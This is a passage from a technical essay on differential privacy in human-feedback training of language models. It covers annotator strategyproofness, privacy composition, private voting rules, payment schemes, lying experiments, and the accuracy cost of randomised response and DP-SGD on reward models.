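At ε = 0.1, two annotators who trade votes can gain at most 0.10 each. Avigad's slides apply the argument to the sum of the coalition members' utilities. Payments between members don't change this sum, so the coalition can't exceed the limit by bribing its own members.

The protection weakens quickly as the coalition grows. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 for five annotators, 0.46 for ten and 0.91 for thirty. Limiting a coalition of ten to a gain of 0.05 requires ε = 0.01. The same bound applies to one person who secretly works under ten accounts, unless the developer can link the accounts and treat them as one annotator. The bound also limits what k honest annotators with a shared preference can achieve.

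Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the total slack from δ grows faster than linearly in k, the number of annotators who change their feedback. Each change multiplies the slack from earlier changes by e^ε and adds another δ, so k changes produce a total slack of (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ. With ε = 1 and ten annotators, a δ of one in a million becomes a slack of about 0.013. The guarantee is weak here mainly because kε is already 10.

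### What happens when the developer retrains the model

Strategyproof procedures can stop being strategyproof when a developer uses them one after another. Suppose a developer keeps model A unless a majority prefers a new candidate. Candidate B arrives first, and candidate C then challenges the winner. Three annotators have these preferences:

- First annotator: A, B, C
- Second annotator: B, C, A
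- Third annotator: C, A, B

A majority vote between two models is strategyproof on its own, but a series of such votes can be manipulated. With honest votes, A beats B and then loses to C, the first annotator's last choice. If she votes for B in the first round, B beats A and then C, so she gets her second choice instead.

When differentially private procedures are run in sequence, their privacy parameters add. Suppose the first procedure has parameter ε₁ and the second has ε₂. The probability of any pair of results is the probability of the first result times the probability of the second given the first. One annotator can change these two probabilities by factors of at most e^(ε₁) and e^(ε₂), so she can change their product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). This holds even if the developer designs the second procedure after seeing the first result. The most she can gain from a lie planned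 across both rounds is therefore bounded by the theorem with parameter ε₁ + ε₂.

If a developer retrains every month on the same annotators' judgements, with ε = 0.1 each time, the total ε after a year is 1.2. The bound on what one annotator can gain by lying rises from 0.05 to 0.54. With weekly retraining, the total is 5.2 and the bound is 0.99. To keep the yearly total at 0.1, each monthly run would need an ε of about 0.008, which means much more noise.

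These totals can be too pessimistic. If the developer trains all twelve models from scratch on the same stored judgements, with fresh noise each time, and an annotator's utility is the average of their worth to her, a lie gains her at most 0.05 on average. The gain from each model is at most 0.05, so the average gain is too. The total matters when one run affects the next, for example because the current model writes the responses that annotators will judge next month. It also matters when the developer trains several models and keeps one of them.

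The bound also doesn't grow for an annotator who contributes to only one run. Later models may build on the one she influenced, but as long as nobody uses her judgements again, training those models is only further computation on a differentially private result. Hiring new annotators for each run therefore keeps the bound at 0.05 for each of them, although a company that places a new annotator in every run has a coalition of twelve by the end of the year.

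There is also a better way of adding up many small amounts. The reading list *cs208 annotated bibliography* credits Dwork and colleagues (2010) with the advanced composition theorem. For T runs, each with parameter ε, it gives a total of

ε · √(2T · ln(1/δ)) + T · ε · (e^ε − 1)

in exchange for a slack of δ. The main term grows with the square root of T, because random gains and losses of privacy in different runs partly cancel. For 1,000 runs at ε = 0.01, simple addition gives 10, while this formula gives about 1.8 with δ at one in a million. The bound on a liar's gain falls from 0.9999 to about 0.71. For twelve monthly runs at ε = 0.1, however, the formula gives 1.9, which is worse than simple addition. It is more useful inside a single training run, where a neural network may take thousands of small noisy steps.

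### A procedure can be strategyproof without being private

The converse of the theorem is false, because a strategyproof procedure need not be differentially private. It can give one annotator a large influence on the result, as long as she can't gain by lying. Suppose five annotators name their ideal level of formality, and their answers are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The median is 5. If the middle annotator changes her answer to 3, the median becomes 3. The probability of the result 5 falls from 1 to 0, which no value of ε permits. Yet she has no reason to lie, because the median is already her ideal level.

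Random dictatorship shows another difference, since it is strategyproof but not ε-differentially private for any ε. It draws one annotator at random and adopts her favourite response, so lying can't help her. With 101 annotators, a response that only one of them names wins with probability 1/101. If that annotator names another response, the probability falls to 0. The ratio between the two probabilities is infinite, even though no annotator can change the probability of any outcome by more than 1/101.

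That ratio matters for privacy because the appearance of the rare response would reveal her vote, but a difference of 1/101 gives her little incentive to lie. The largest difference in probability that one annotator can cause limits the gain from a lie, and the tight bound in the table is the largest difference that ε-differential privacy allows. A developer who cares only about strategic annotators could therefore use procedures that would be unacceptable for protecting secrets.

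### What private voting rules give up

Several papers present voting rules designed to be private. Lee's *Efficient, Private, and Eps-Strategyproof Elicitation of Tournament Voting Rules* (2015) covers rules that need only a table of pairwise counts, which shows how many voters prefer each candidate to each of the others. These rules include the Borda count and the Copeland, Kemeny–Young and Schulze methods. A developer who pools comparisons collects an incomplete version of this table.

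Lee's algorithms find an approximate winner from limited voter information, and they are both private and approximately strategyproof. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2014) had earlier defined approximate winners and shown how to find them efficiently for the Borda count and for the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. Lee extends efficient elicitation to the wider class of rules and improves the known approximations for approximately strategyproof voting when there are many candidates.

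A differentially private voting rule can guarantee at best an approximate winner. In *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting*, Li and colleagues prove that no ε-differentially private rule, however large ε is, satisfies either the Condorcet criterion or Pareto efficiency, two basic requirements on voting rules. The Condorcet criterion requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Pareto efficiency requires that a candidate never win if every voter prefers the same other candidate.

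Both requirements force some response to have a probability of exactly 0 on some set of votes. We can turn that set of votes into any other by changing one voter at a time, and each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε. The probability therefore stays 0 on every set of votes, so the response can never win, even if every voter ranks it first. This contradicts the requirement we started from.

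Li and colleagues then ask how closely a private rule can follow the Condorcet criterion. They show that no private rule can guarantee that the Condorcet winner is more than e^ε times as likely to win as each of the other responses. With two responses, a rule can guarantee the majority's favourite at most a 52.5% chance of winning at ε = 0.1 and a 73.1% chance at ε = 1. The worst case is a majority of one vote, where switching a single voter reverses who should win. Hiring more annotators doesn't raise the guarantee, because even a million annotators can split that closely between two responses. A rule can do much better when the majority is clear.

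Li and colleagues show that private voting rules can follow unanimous preferences more reliably as the number of voters grows. Suppose 101 annotators compare five responses and all prefer A to B. With ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism based on Borda scores makes A at least 3.5 times as likely to win as B, and no private rule that treats all responses alike can guarantee a factor above 12.5. With 1,000 annotators and the same ε, the Borda version guarantees a factor of about 268,000.

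A rule can't be as good as possible in both respects. With 101 annotators, two responses and ε = 1, one private rule picks the majority's favourite with probability 73.1%, whatever the margin. That is the highest probability privacy allows for a majority of one, but the rule also picks the wrong response 26.9% of the time when all the annotators agree. The exponential mechanism is almost certain to pick a unanimous favourite, but picks the majority's favourite only 62% of the time when the split is 51 to 50. Li and colleagues prove that differential privacy creates such conflicts even between requirements that ordinary voting rules can satisfy together.

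Li and colleagues restate the incentive theorem for annotators who can rank responses but not put numbers on them. For any cut-off in an annotator's true ranking, such as her top two responses, her chance of getting a result above the cut-off is at least e^−ε times as large if she is honest as it is if she lies. At ε = 0.1, if some lie would give her one of her top two responses half the time, honesty gives her one at least 45% of the time. Their private rules, which add noise to the pairwise majorities until one response beats all the others, do not satisfy the exact version with e^−ε replaced by 1, so some lies still help, though the noise limits by how much.

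## If no single report matters much, why would anyone report truthfully?

The theorem that leaves people little to gain by lying also leaves them little to gain by telling the truth. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) point out in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that under differential privacy every report is close to optimal, whether it is true, false or random.

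The earlier vote between a formal and a chatty style had 101 annotators, a 60–41 split and ε = 1. One supporter of the formal style who switched her vote lowered its chance of winning by about one hundredth of a percentage point. If a win for the formal style is worth $10 to her, voting against it costs her about a tenth of a cent on average, so a rival company could buy her vote for a cent. She also has little reason to read the responses carefully, since a minute of reading costs her 25 cents if her time is worth $15 an hour. The theorem doesn't cover bribes or the effort of reading, because it applies only to what she gains from the result.

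Large groups have some of this problem even without differential privacy. In a majority vote that splits 60 to 41, changing any one vote would not change the result. But if the other 100 annotators split evenly, the remaining vote decides the result without differential privacy, while with differential privacy at ε = 0.1 it can change the probability of a result by at most five percentage points.

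### Small gains from lying can add up

A lie can be someone's best report whatever the others do, even if it gains her very little. Nissim and colleagues show this with a pricing example. Suppose 1,000 buyers each value a program at $1.10, and the seller uses the exponential mechanism with ε = 0.1 to choose between a price of 50 cents and $1. Each buyer can make the lower price slightly more likely by claiming to value the program at only 60 cents. If everyone is honest, the price is almost certainly $1 and the seller earns $1,000. If everyone lies, the price is almost certainly 50 cents and the seller earns $500. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only what one buyer can gain while the other reports stay fixed.

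Exaggeration works the same way when annotators choose probabilistically. If every annotator always picks the response they favour, the comparisons still show which response each one prefers, but not how strongly.

Xiao's *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?* (2012) gives an example in which lying to the exponential mechanism helps. Two people report their ideal points on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mechanism favours points with a small total distance from both reports. Suppose the ideals are 0 and 2/3, and ε = 1. If the second person is honest, the result is on average 0.281 away from her ideal. If she claims that her ideal is 1, every point has the same total distance, so the mechanism picks a point uniformly at random and the average falls to 0.278. Xiao proves that the lie helps at every ε. Choosing the median instead would be strategyproof.

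### A lottery between two procedures

Nissim and colleagues restore exact strategyproofness by choosing at random between two procedures. With high probability, the organiser runs the exponential mechanism, where people gain little by lying. Otherwise, she runs a procedure that ignores the common good and leaves people worse off if they lie.

Suppose a lie gains at most 0.01 in the private procedure and costs at least 0.1 in the costly one, which runs with probability q. Lying can't pay if

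0.1 · q ≥ 0.01 · (1 − q)

so q must be at least 1/11, or about 9%. An outside reward for lying makes this harder. If someone offers the liar a bribe worth 0.02 to her, q must be at least 3/11, or about 27%.

The inefficient procedure requires people to act after the result is chosen, for example by choosing which school to attend. The organiser picks a result at random, without looking at the reports. She then makes each person take the action that would be best for someone with the preferences that person reported. A report therefore can't influence the result, but it determines how much its author benefits from that result.

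One of the paper's applications is placing public facilities. Suppose a town consists of one street with 11 sites, numbered 0 to 10, and wants two libraries close to its residents. In the procedure that penalizes lying, the town puts the libraries on a random pair of neighbouring sites and makes each resident use the one nearer to her reported address. A resident of site 3 who claims to live at site 6 has to walk one site further if the libraries are at 3 and 4, at 4 and 5, or at 5 and 6. These are three of the ten possible pairs, so the lie lengthens her walk by 0.3 sites on average, or 0.03 if the length of the street counts as 1. Even the smallest lie, to a neighbouring address, adds 0.01 on average.

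Nissim and colleagues prove that honesty is optimal if

q · p · γ ≥ 2ε

For every lie, there is a result under which the liar loses the most. Here γ is the smallest of these losses, and p is the smallest probability with which the costly procedure picks such a result. For the libraries, both are 0.1. The 2ε is the paper's bound on the gain from lying, and the tight bound from the previous section would allow ε/2 instead.

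The lottery loses utility whenever it runs the costly procedure, and a small ε also makes the private procedure less accurate. A larger ε improves the accuracy but requires a larger q. Nissim and colleagues choose ε to balance the two losses. If the aim is to maximise average utility and there are N possible results, the expected loss is at most

6 · √( ln(n·p·γ·N/2) / (p·γ·n) )

once n is large enough. The loss shrinks like 1/√n, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. For the town's two libraries, the bound is 0.22 of the street's length with a million residents and 0.025 with 100 million. The real loss may be much smaller, but a guarantee of more than two sites of extra walking is weak for a town of a million. Choosing the two sites independently in the costly procedure would be worse still, with a bound of 0.69, because the results that expose a lie would come up less often.

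The method has several conditions:

- One person must have little effect on the objective for any fixed result. Average utility qualifies, but the revenue from auctioning a single item doesn't, because one bidder can raise the maximum from zero to one.
- For every possible lie, there must be some result after which the liar would want to act differently from the person she pretends to be.
- The number of possible results can't grow too fast with the number of people.

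If residents can live anywhere on the street instead of at fixed sites, they may still gain from very small lies, and the loss shrinks only at a rate of (ln n)/n^(1/3).

Binding people to their reports isn't enough to make them honest without the private procedure. Suppose 50 buyers each value a program at $1.10, and the seller picks whichever of two prices, 1 cent or $1, earns more. If they all claim a value of 1 cent, they all buy at that price. A single honest report would raise the price to $1 and cut the honest buyer's gain from $1.09 to 10 cents. A small chance of punishment can't outweigh that difference, so they all keep lying.

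The lottery makes honesty the best choice, but only by a small margin. With a million residents, the town would run the costly procedure about 7% of the time. Even someone who told the largest possible lie would lose less than 0.01 on average, so a resident who finds the form tedious may still not bother to answer truthfully.

### Making people live with their own answers

A report can matter to the person who makes it even if it hardly affects anyone else. Pai and Roth suggest that the seller in a private auction treat each reported value as a binding offer. A buyer's report then determines whether she buys, though it still hardly affects the price. If she values a program at $10 but reports $12, she has to buy it when the price is $11.

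*Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky, 2012) applies the same idea to a poll. A publisher asks readers which of its magazines they like best and sends each reader a copy of the one she names. A reader who lies gets a magazine she likes less, and her loss is the same whether ten people take part or ten million. The publisher never has to run a deliberately bad procedure.

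These papers don't discuss reward models, so applying their results to reward models is an extrapolation. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a travel plan and sees summaries of two options. The developer could give her the full plan only for the summary she picks. If she misreported, she would get the plan she wanted less, however little her comparison affected the trained model. Giving her a model fitted to her own judgements would have a similar effect over a longer period.

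Neither idea would give a paid annotator much reason to be truthful when she judges answers to strangers' questions, because she has no use for the travel plan. The developer could include some comparisons whose right answer it already knows and reduce her pay for mistakes. That would discourage random clicking, but it wouldn't catch lies about her own taste, which only she knows. A company that pays people to lie could also compensate them for the occasional bad travel plan.

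### Paying for honesty

Huang and Kannan, in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, make the exponential mechanism exactly strategyproof by charging participants. They use the fact that its probabilities maximise

expected total utility + (2/ε) · entropy

where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible results. The charge for each participant is the highest value this sum could reach if she were absent, minus what the sum comes to with her present but her own utility left out. Once she has paid, she is left with the whole sum, including her own utility, minus an amount she can't affect. The mechanism maximises this sum for the utilities people report, so she does best by reporting hers truthfully.

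Suppose 100 other annotators split evenly between responses A and B, and each values her favourite $10 more than the alternative, the largest difference anyone may report. One more annotator values A $5 more than B. With ε = 1 and $10 as the unit of utility, her options are:

| Report | Chance of A | Expected value | Charge | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 (honest) | 56% | $2.81 | $0.16 | $2.66 |
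| $10 (exaggerated) | 62% | $3.11 | $0.61 | $2.51 |

Without the charge, exaggerating would gain her 30 cents. With it, she loses 15.

A developer could subtract such charges from wages, but annotators would have to state their preferences in money instead of picking a response. The charges can also reveal people's reports, so Huang and Kannan add noise to them. The charges give annotators little reason to make an effort, too. If the other annotators split 60 to 40, the same exaggeration costs far less than a cent.

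*Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2015) describes a method that pays people instead of charging them. An analyst wants to predict a number that each person reports, using features that nobody can falsify. She splits the people into two groups and fits a private linear model to each. She pays each person according to how well the other group's model agrees with the prediction that their own report would suggest. For most people, honesty is approximately the best response if the others are honest, and the total payment shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows. The method assumes that one linear rule underlies everyone's data. Judgements of taste may not follow one, and an annotator with unusual tastes might earn more by imitating the majority.

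### People who would lie to protect their privacy

So far, participants have been assumed to care only about the result and their payments. But an annotator may also want to hide what she thinks, for example because she prefers a joke that her employer would find offensive. Differential privacy limits what the result reveals about her but doesn't eliminate it, and the remaining loss of privacy may outweigh the benefit of reporting honestly.

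Xiao shows that truthfulness can fail when people value their privacy. Suppose an agency chooses a site for a hospital from noisy counts of where people live, and publishes the counts as well. If people don't care about leaked information, the procedure is both strategyproof and private. But in some situations, the benefit a resident loses by giving a false address shrinks exponentially with the number of residents, while the information the counts reveal about her doesn't shrink. So with enough residents, she does better by lying even if she values her privacy only slightly.

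This result depends on how one measures privacy loss. In Xiao's approach, a person who answers without regard to the truth reveals nothing and loses no privacy. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky criticise an early version of this measure with an example in which Alice asks Bob whether he prefers his sandwich on rye or wholewheat, and she considers each equally likely. The measure assigns Bob the largest possible privacy loss if he tells the truth and none if he answers at random. Yet in both cases Alice expects him to ask for rye half the time, so she can't tell which strategy he used.

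Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, assume instead that a person loses little privacy from a result if it would have been about equally likely whatever she reported. They study the two-candidate election with a noisy vote margin, described earlier, and let the organiser announce only the winner. For any fixed noise, a lie affects the voter's utility or loss of privacy only if it changes the winner, in which case it defeats her favourite. She therefore votes honestly if electing her favourite matters to her at least twice as much as the largest loss of privacy a result can cause her.

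Suppose this cost is at most $20 times ε and her favourite's victory is worth $5 to her. Then voting honestly is her best choice at any ε up to 0.125. Chen and colleagues also prove that the expected number of voters who get their preferred candidate is within 1/ε of the maximum. At ε = 0.125, the expected shortfall is at most eight voters, whether a thousand people vote or a million.

Voters in this election still have a reason to vote honestly when their chance of changing the outcome is very small, because the expected harm to their privacy shrinks along with the expected benefit. The effort of reading two responses doesn't shrink, so the result of Chen and colleagues addresses the objection about privacy but not the one about effort. Their result also excludes voters who don't care who wins, since even a tiny privacy concern could decide how they vote.

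Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky assume only that a person's privacy cost is at most v · ε, where v differs between people. No procedure can satisfy people with an arbitrarily high v, so theirs guarantees that honesty is optimal for everyone whose v is below a set threshold. Those above it may lie, but they still get differential privacy. Suppose the readers in the magazine poll lose at least $2 by naming the wrong magazine, and the threshold is $40. Honesty is then optimal for everyone below the threshold if ε is less than 0.05. With 10,000 readers, two magazines, 100 readers above the threshold and ε just under 0.05, the winner has at least a 95% chance of being within about 320 supporters of the true favourite.

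They also adapt the lottery to people who value privacy, but it then has to run the less desirable procedure more often. As Xiao notes, the original lottery isn't private, because what people have to do afterwards reveals what they reported. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky therefore assume that cryptography reveals only the result and hides even which magazine each reader receives.

### What people do when lying pays little

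All these models assume that people don't mind lying. If an annotator dislikes lying even slightly, a small gain may not tempt her to lie, so the indifference objection becomes less serious.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in Disguise*, tested this by asking people to roll a die in private and report the number. A report of one to five paid that many Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. Nobody could check an individual report, but if everyone had been honest, each number would have made up about 17% of the reports. Instead, 35% of participants reported a five and about 6% reported a six. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that 39% of participants were fully honest and about 20% lied to get the maximum payment. Others lied but claimed less than the maximum, for example by reporting a four.

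*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and their behaviour changed little even when the stakes rose as much as 500-fold. This supports the view that many annotators would be honest without much incentive, but it also weakens the case for differential privacy as a deterrent. If liars respond so little to the size of the gain, reducing it from a dollar to a cent may not stop many of them. Participants also reported a number they could see without effort, so the experiments don't show whether an annotator would read two long responses carefully.

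Privacy might also encourage honesty more directly, by making people less afraid to admit something. Most of the evidence comes from studies of randomised response, the coin-flipping technique described earlier. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2005), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, reviewed six studies in which researchers already knew the true answers. People still gave false answers 38% of the time under randomised response, compared with 42% in ordinary face-to-face interviews. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, found a clearer benefit. They asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion. Direct questions substantially underestimated the official count of votes against the measure, while randomised response came much closer.

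The noise can also make people less honest. *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which the technique sometimes produced lower estimates than direct questions, and even negative ones. Participants worried that others would take a "yes" given only because of the coin as a confession, so they said "no" when instructed to say "yes". A developer who adds noise centrally avoids this problem, because annotators just give their judgements. But annotators have to trust the developer with their true answers, and a privacy guarantee can't make them more candid if they don't know about it or don't believe it.

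## What does it cost to limit the influence of a single comparison?

A developer can add the noise that differential privacy requires either to the annotators' judgements or to the calculations that use them. The simplest way to add it to the judgements is randomised response, the coin-flipping technique from the survey example. Chowdhury and colleagues apply it to comparisons. A program keeps each judgement with probability

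e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise reverses it, so that "A is better" becomes "B is better". The program keeps 95% of judgements at ε = 3, 73% at ε = 1 and only 52.5% at ε = 0.1. It doesn't alter the prompts or responses, so this method gives label privacy.

### Correcting for the reversed judgements

Reversals make annotators' overall preference look weaker than it is. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B. At ε = 1, the program records about 59 judgements for A on average. A reward model fitted to these would score A only 0.37 higher than B, compared with 0.85 if it were fitted to the true judgements.

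The developer can correct for this with weights, as the company did in the survey example. Each recorded judgement gets a weight of e^ε/(e^ε − 1), and the opposite judgement gets a weight of −1/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1, a recorded judgement for A counts as 1.58 judgements for A and −0.58 judgements for B. Chowdhury and colleagues build these weights into the loss function (the quantity that fitting minimises), multiplied by a constant that doesn't change which scores fit best.

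The correction also magnifies random variation. With 100 annotators, the estimated number who prefer A has a standard deviation of about 10 at ε = 1 and about 100 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the estimate could easily be an impossible number, such as −30 or 170.

The same method works if annotators pick the best of several responses, but it adds more noise. With four responses and ε = 1, the program keeps only 48% of the choices and replaces each of the rest with one of the other three responses at random.

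*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent correction for direct preference optimisation. For a given prompt and pair of responses, the annotator's judgement determines only the size of the training step and its direction along a fixed line. If the policy's current probabilities imply a 30% chance of the opposite judgement, the ordinary step has size 0.3 towards the response the annotator chose. If she had chosen the other response, the step would have size 0.7 in the opposite direction.

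Their method, PrivDPO, replaces the 0.3 with a random number. At ε = 1, it is 0.88 with probability 73% and −1.28 with probability 27%, for an average of 0.3. At ε = 0.1, the number is either 9.8 or −10.2, so a single comparison causes a very large step that goes the wrong way almost half the time.

Jiang and colleagues' criticism that randomised response biases training applies only to the uncorrected version. With the weights above, randomised response produces the same steps as PrivDPO, with the same probabilities. Jiang and colleagues report that PrivDPO outperformed other private methods on three benchmarks, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Corrected randomised response should do equally well in a single pass through the data. It also lets the developer reuse the reversed judgements as often as it likes, while PrivDPO uses up another ε in every pass because it draws new random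 numbers.

### Adding noise to the training steps

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, leaves the judgements unchanged and adds noise during training. Training normally consists of many small steps. At each step, the developer calculates a gradient for every comparison in a batch. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that the comparison would make to the model's weights. The average of these gradients determines the step.

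DP-SGD changes this procedure in two ways, as Cho and Sun describe. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the developer shortens it to length C without changing its direction. After adding up the gradients, the developer adds a random number to each coordinate of the sum.

Suppose a linear reward model uses two features. The response an annotator chose scores 0.4 higher than the other on the first feature and 0.3 lower on the second. If the model gives each response an even chance of being chosen, the change computed from this comparison is half that difference, (0.2, −0.15), which has length 0.25. With C = 0.2, the developer shortens it to (0.16, −0.12). Replacing this comparison with any other can alter the sum by at most 2C, or 0.4, and the developer chooses enough noise to mask a difference of that size. Privacy losses from all the steps accumulate under the composition rules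 described earlier, so the developer uses software to find the amount of noise needed for a chosen total ε and δ.

Unlike randomised response, DP-SGD also covers the prompts and responses, which matters when users write their own prompts.

Both changes make training less accurate. Shortening the gradients distorts their average if many are longer than C. The noise grows with the size of the model because every weight gets its own random number. Its total length is about 45 times the noise in one weight for a model with 2,000 weights, and 1,000 times for a model with a million. DP-SGD also needs a separate gradient for each comparison. According to Jiang and colleagues, one gradient can take more than 100 gigabytes of memory for a model with 32 billion weights.

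Cho and Sun reduce these drawbacks by applying DP-SGD only to a linear reward model. Its gradients can't be longer than 2L, where L is the length of the longest feature vector, so a developer who sets C = 2L never has to shorten one. The gradients for training a policy have no such limit and can become very long when the policy gives a response a very low probability.

### How much data the noise uses up

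Suppose the developer has N comparisons in all and fits a linear reward model with d weights. Even without privacy, the estimated weights have an error of order √(d/N), because annotators judge probabilistically. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that randomised response adds an error of order

√(d/N) / (e^ε − 1)

and that no other method in the local model can improve on this rate. In the central model, they find an extra error of order

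poly(d) / (εN)

where poly(d) stands for a power of d. Their central method adds one random term to the loss function instead of adding noise at every training step.

Ignoring constant factors, the table gives the extra error as a multiple of the ordinary error for d = 100 and ε = 0.1. The central column uses their upper bound, which makes this multiple √d/(ε√N).

| Comparisons (N) | Extra error, local model | Extra error, central model |
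|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 9.5 | 0.01 |

In the local model, each comparison has its own noise. More comparisons reduce the total error, but the noise still matters 9.5 times as much as the ordinary error. In the central model, the developer adds noise once, and the amount doesn't depend on N, so it matters less as the dataset grows.

The missing constants can be large. One of them depends on δ and is about 11 when δ is one in a million, so the developer might need more than 100 times as many comparisons to reach the multiples in the central column. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 artificial comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the error was smallest without privacy and largest in the local model, as expected.

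Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, describe the local cost as a loss of data. By their calculation, N randomised comparisons are worth about as much as

N · ((e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1))²

ordinary ones. The fraction inside the square is also the tight bound on what a participant can gain by lying. A developer who uses randomised response to limit the gain from one false comparison to η therefore keeps the equivalent of only η² of its data. At ε = 0.1, the limit on the gain is 0.05, and 400 comparisons are worth about as much as one. At ε = 1, the limit is 0.46, and about five comparisons are worth as much as one.

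### Results with language models

Wu and colleagues tested randomised response on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about one billion parameters, using 38,821 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. They fitted a reward model to the randomised judgements and trained the policy on its scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The third column below applies their formula to a dataset of this size.

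| ε | Limit on the gain from one false comparison | Equivalent number of ordinary comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 97 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 22,500 | 60.7% |

The starting model had a win rate of 53.8%, and direct preference optimisation without privacy reached 70.4%. If each win rate covers all 2,313 test comparisons, its standard error is about one percentage point. So at ε = 0.1, where the theorem gives a useful limit on the gain from lying, training produced no measurable improvement. Training clearly helped at ε = 2, but there the limit on the gain from one false comparison is 76% of the utility scale. The gap between 60.7% and 70.4% can't be attributed to privacy alone, since the non-private model also used a different training method.

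*PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a partly trained model to try to recover some of the lost information. The developer trains a first model on half of the randomised judgements and uses it to label the pairs in the other half. Each of these pairs now has two unreliable labels, one from the model and one from randomised response. PROPS chooses the more probable label for each pair and continues training on the chosen labels.

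To do this, the developer has to know how often the model is wrong, which the developer can estimate from how often the two labels disagree. At ε = 0.1, randomised response reverses 47.5% of judgements. If the two labels disagree on 49% of the pairs and their errors are independent, the model must be wrong about 30% of the time. This estimate is very sensitive to the disagreement rate, since a rate of 50% would imply that the model is wrong half the time.

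When two labels disagree, the more probable one always comes from the source with the lower error rate. In this example, the developer would therefore use the model's label for every pair in the second half. The annotators who judged those pairs would influence the result only through the estimated error rate. This reduces the noise, but the first half of the annotators would effectively decide for everyone.

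Teku and colleagues tested PROPS on three older models with up to one billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers. PROPS won or tied against ordinary randomised response more than half the time in 16 of 18 tests with ε between 0.1 and 1. The rates ranged from 46% to 86%. Counting ties as successes overstates PROPS's advantage, because even a method of equal quality would score above 50%. PROPS also won or tied 51% to 81% of the time against DP-SGD, although DP-SGD also protected the prompts and responses, which is harder. Adding a third stage made PROPS worse at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, and slightly better at ε = 2.

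Cho and Sun tested their private reward model on features from Gemma-2B-IT, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. They trained only a final linear layer, on 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. The reward model scored the preferred response higher in 58.9% of held-out comparisons at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two methods that used DP-SGD on the policy itself reached only 52% to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

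Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Cho and Sun counted a policy as correct if it gave the preferred response a higher total probability than the other. Longer responses tend to have lower total probabilities whatever their quality, so this measure can make a policy look worse than it is. The comparison also lacks a noiseless version of the same reward model, which would show how much privacy reduced accuracy. The small difference between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 suggests that the reduction was small, and Cho and Sun think the fixed features limited accuracy more than the noise did.

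Their theory also predicts that privacy adds little loss. For a linear reward model, it predicts that the policy's ordinary loss is of order d/N and the extra loss from privacy is of order d/(N²ε²), which is smaller by a factor of Nε². With 32,000 comparisons and ε = 0.5, that factor is 8,000. This probably overstates the difference, because the theory treats some quantities that tend to change with d as constants.

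Simulations by Cho and Sun show more clearly why keeping the noise out of policy training can be better. With 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy, their method lost 43% of the possible improvement. Splitting the data between a private reward model and private policy training lost 106%, and private direct preference optimisation lost 480%, so both alternatives made the policy worse than it was at the start. But with a weak penalty and 100 comparisons, private direct preference optimisation did better than their method.

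A private reward model can also improve a system without training the policy. The developer has the original model write several responses and shows the user the one the reward model scores highest. This causes no further loss of privacy. In an example from Cho and Sun, a user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive. With two or four candidate responses, the method picked an invented number, and with eight or more it picked a refusal. The method can choose a good response only if the original model has written one.

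### An annotator who skips the noise

If the program runs on the annotators' own devices, a dishonest annotator can bypass it, just as she could ignore the coins in the survey.

Suppose a developer asks one annotator to compare two responses, uses a program to randomise her judgement, and adopts the response that the randomised judgement favours. At ε = 0.1, she gets her favourite with probability 52.5% if she follows the instructions and 47.5% if she enters a false judgement. If she bypasses the program and sends her true judgement directly, she always gets her favourite. She gains 47.5 percentage points, more than the theorem's limit of five points at this ε, without lying about her preference.

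With many annotators, the correction for reversed judgements makes the problem worse. At ε = 0.1, response A can expect 47.5% of the recorded judgements if nobody prefers it and 52.5% if everybody does. Any method that estimates A's support accurately has to stretch these five percentage points to cover the whole range from 0% to 100%. Switching one recorded judgement from B to A therefore raises A's estimated total by

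(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

which is about 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1.

In the survey, ignoring the coins added 1.5 to the total, compared with 1 for an ordinary lie. Here, an annotator who prefers B but bypasses the program and always sends A adds 1.6 to A's estimated total at ε = 1, 10.5 at ε = 0.1 and about 100 at ε = 0.01. Lowering ε is meant to reduce the gain from lying, but it gives more influence to anyone who bypasses the program.

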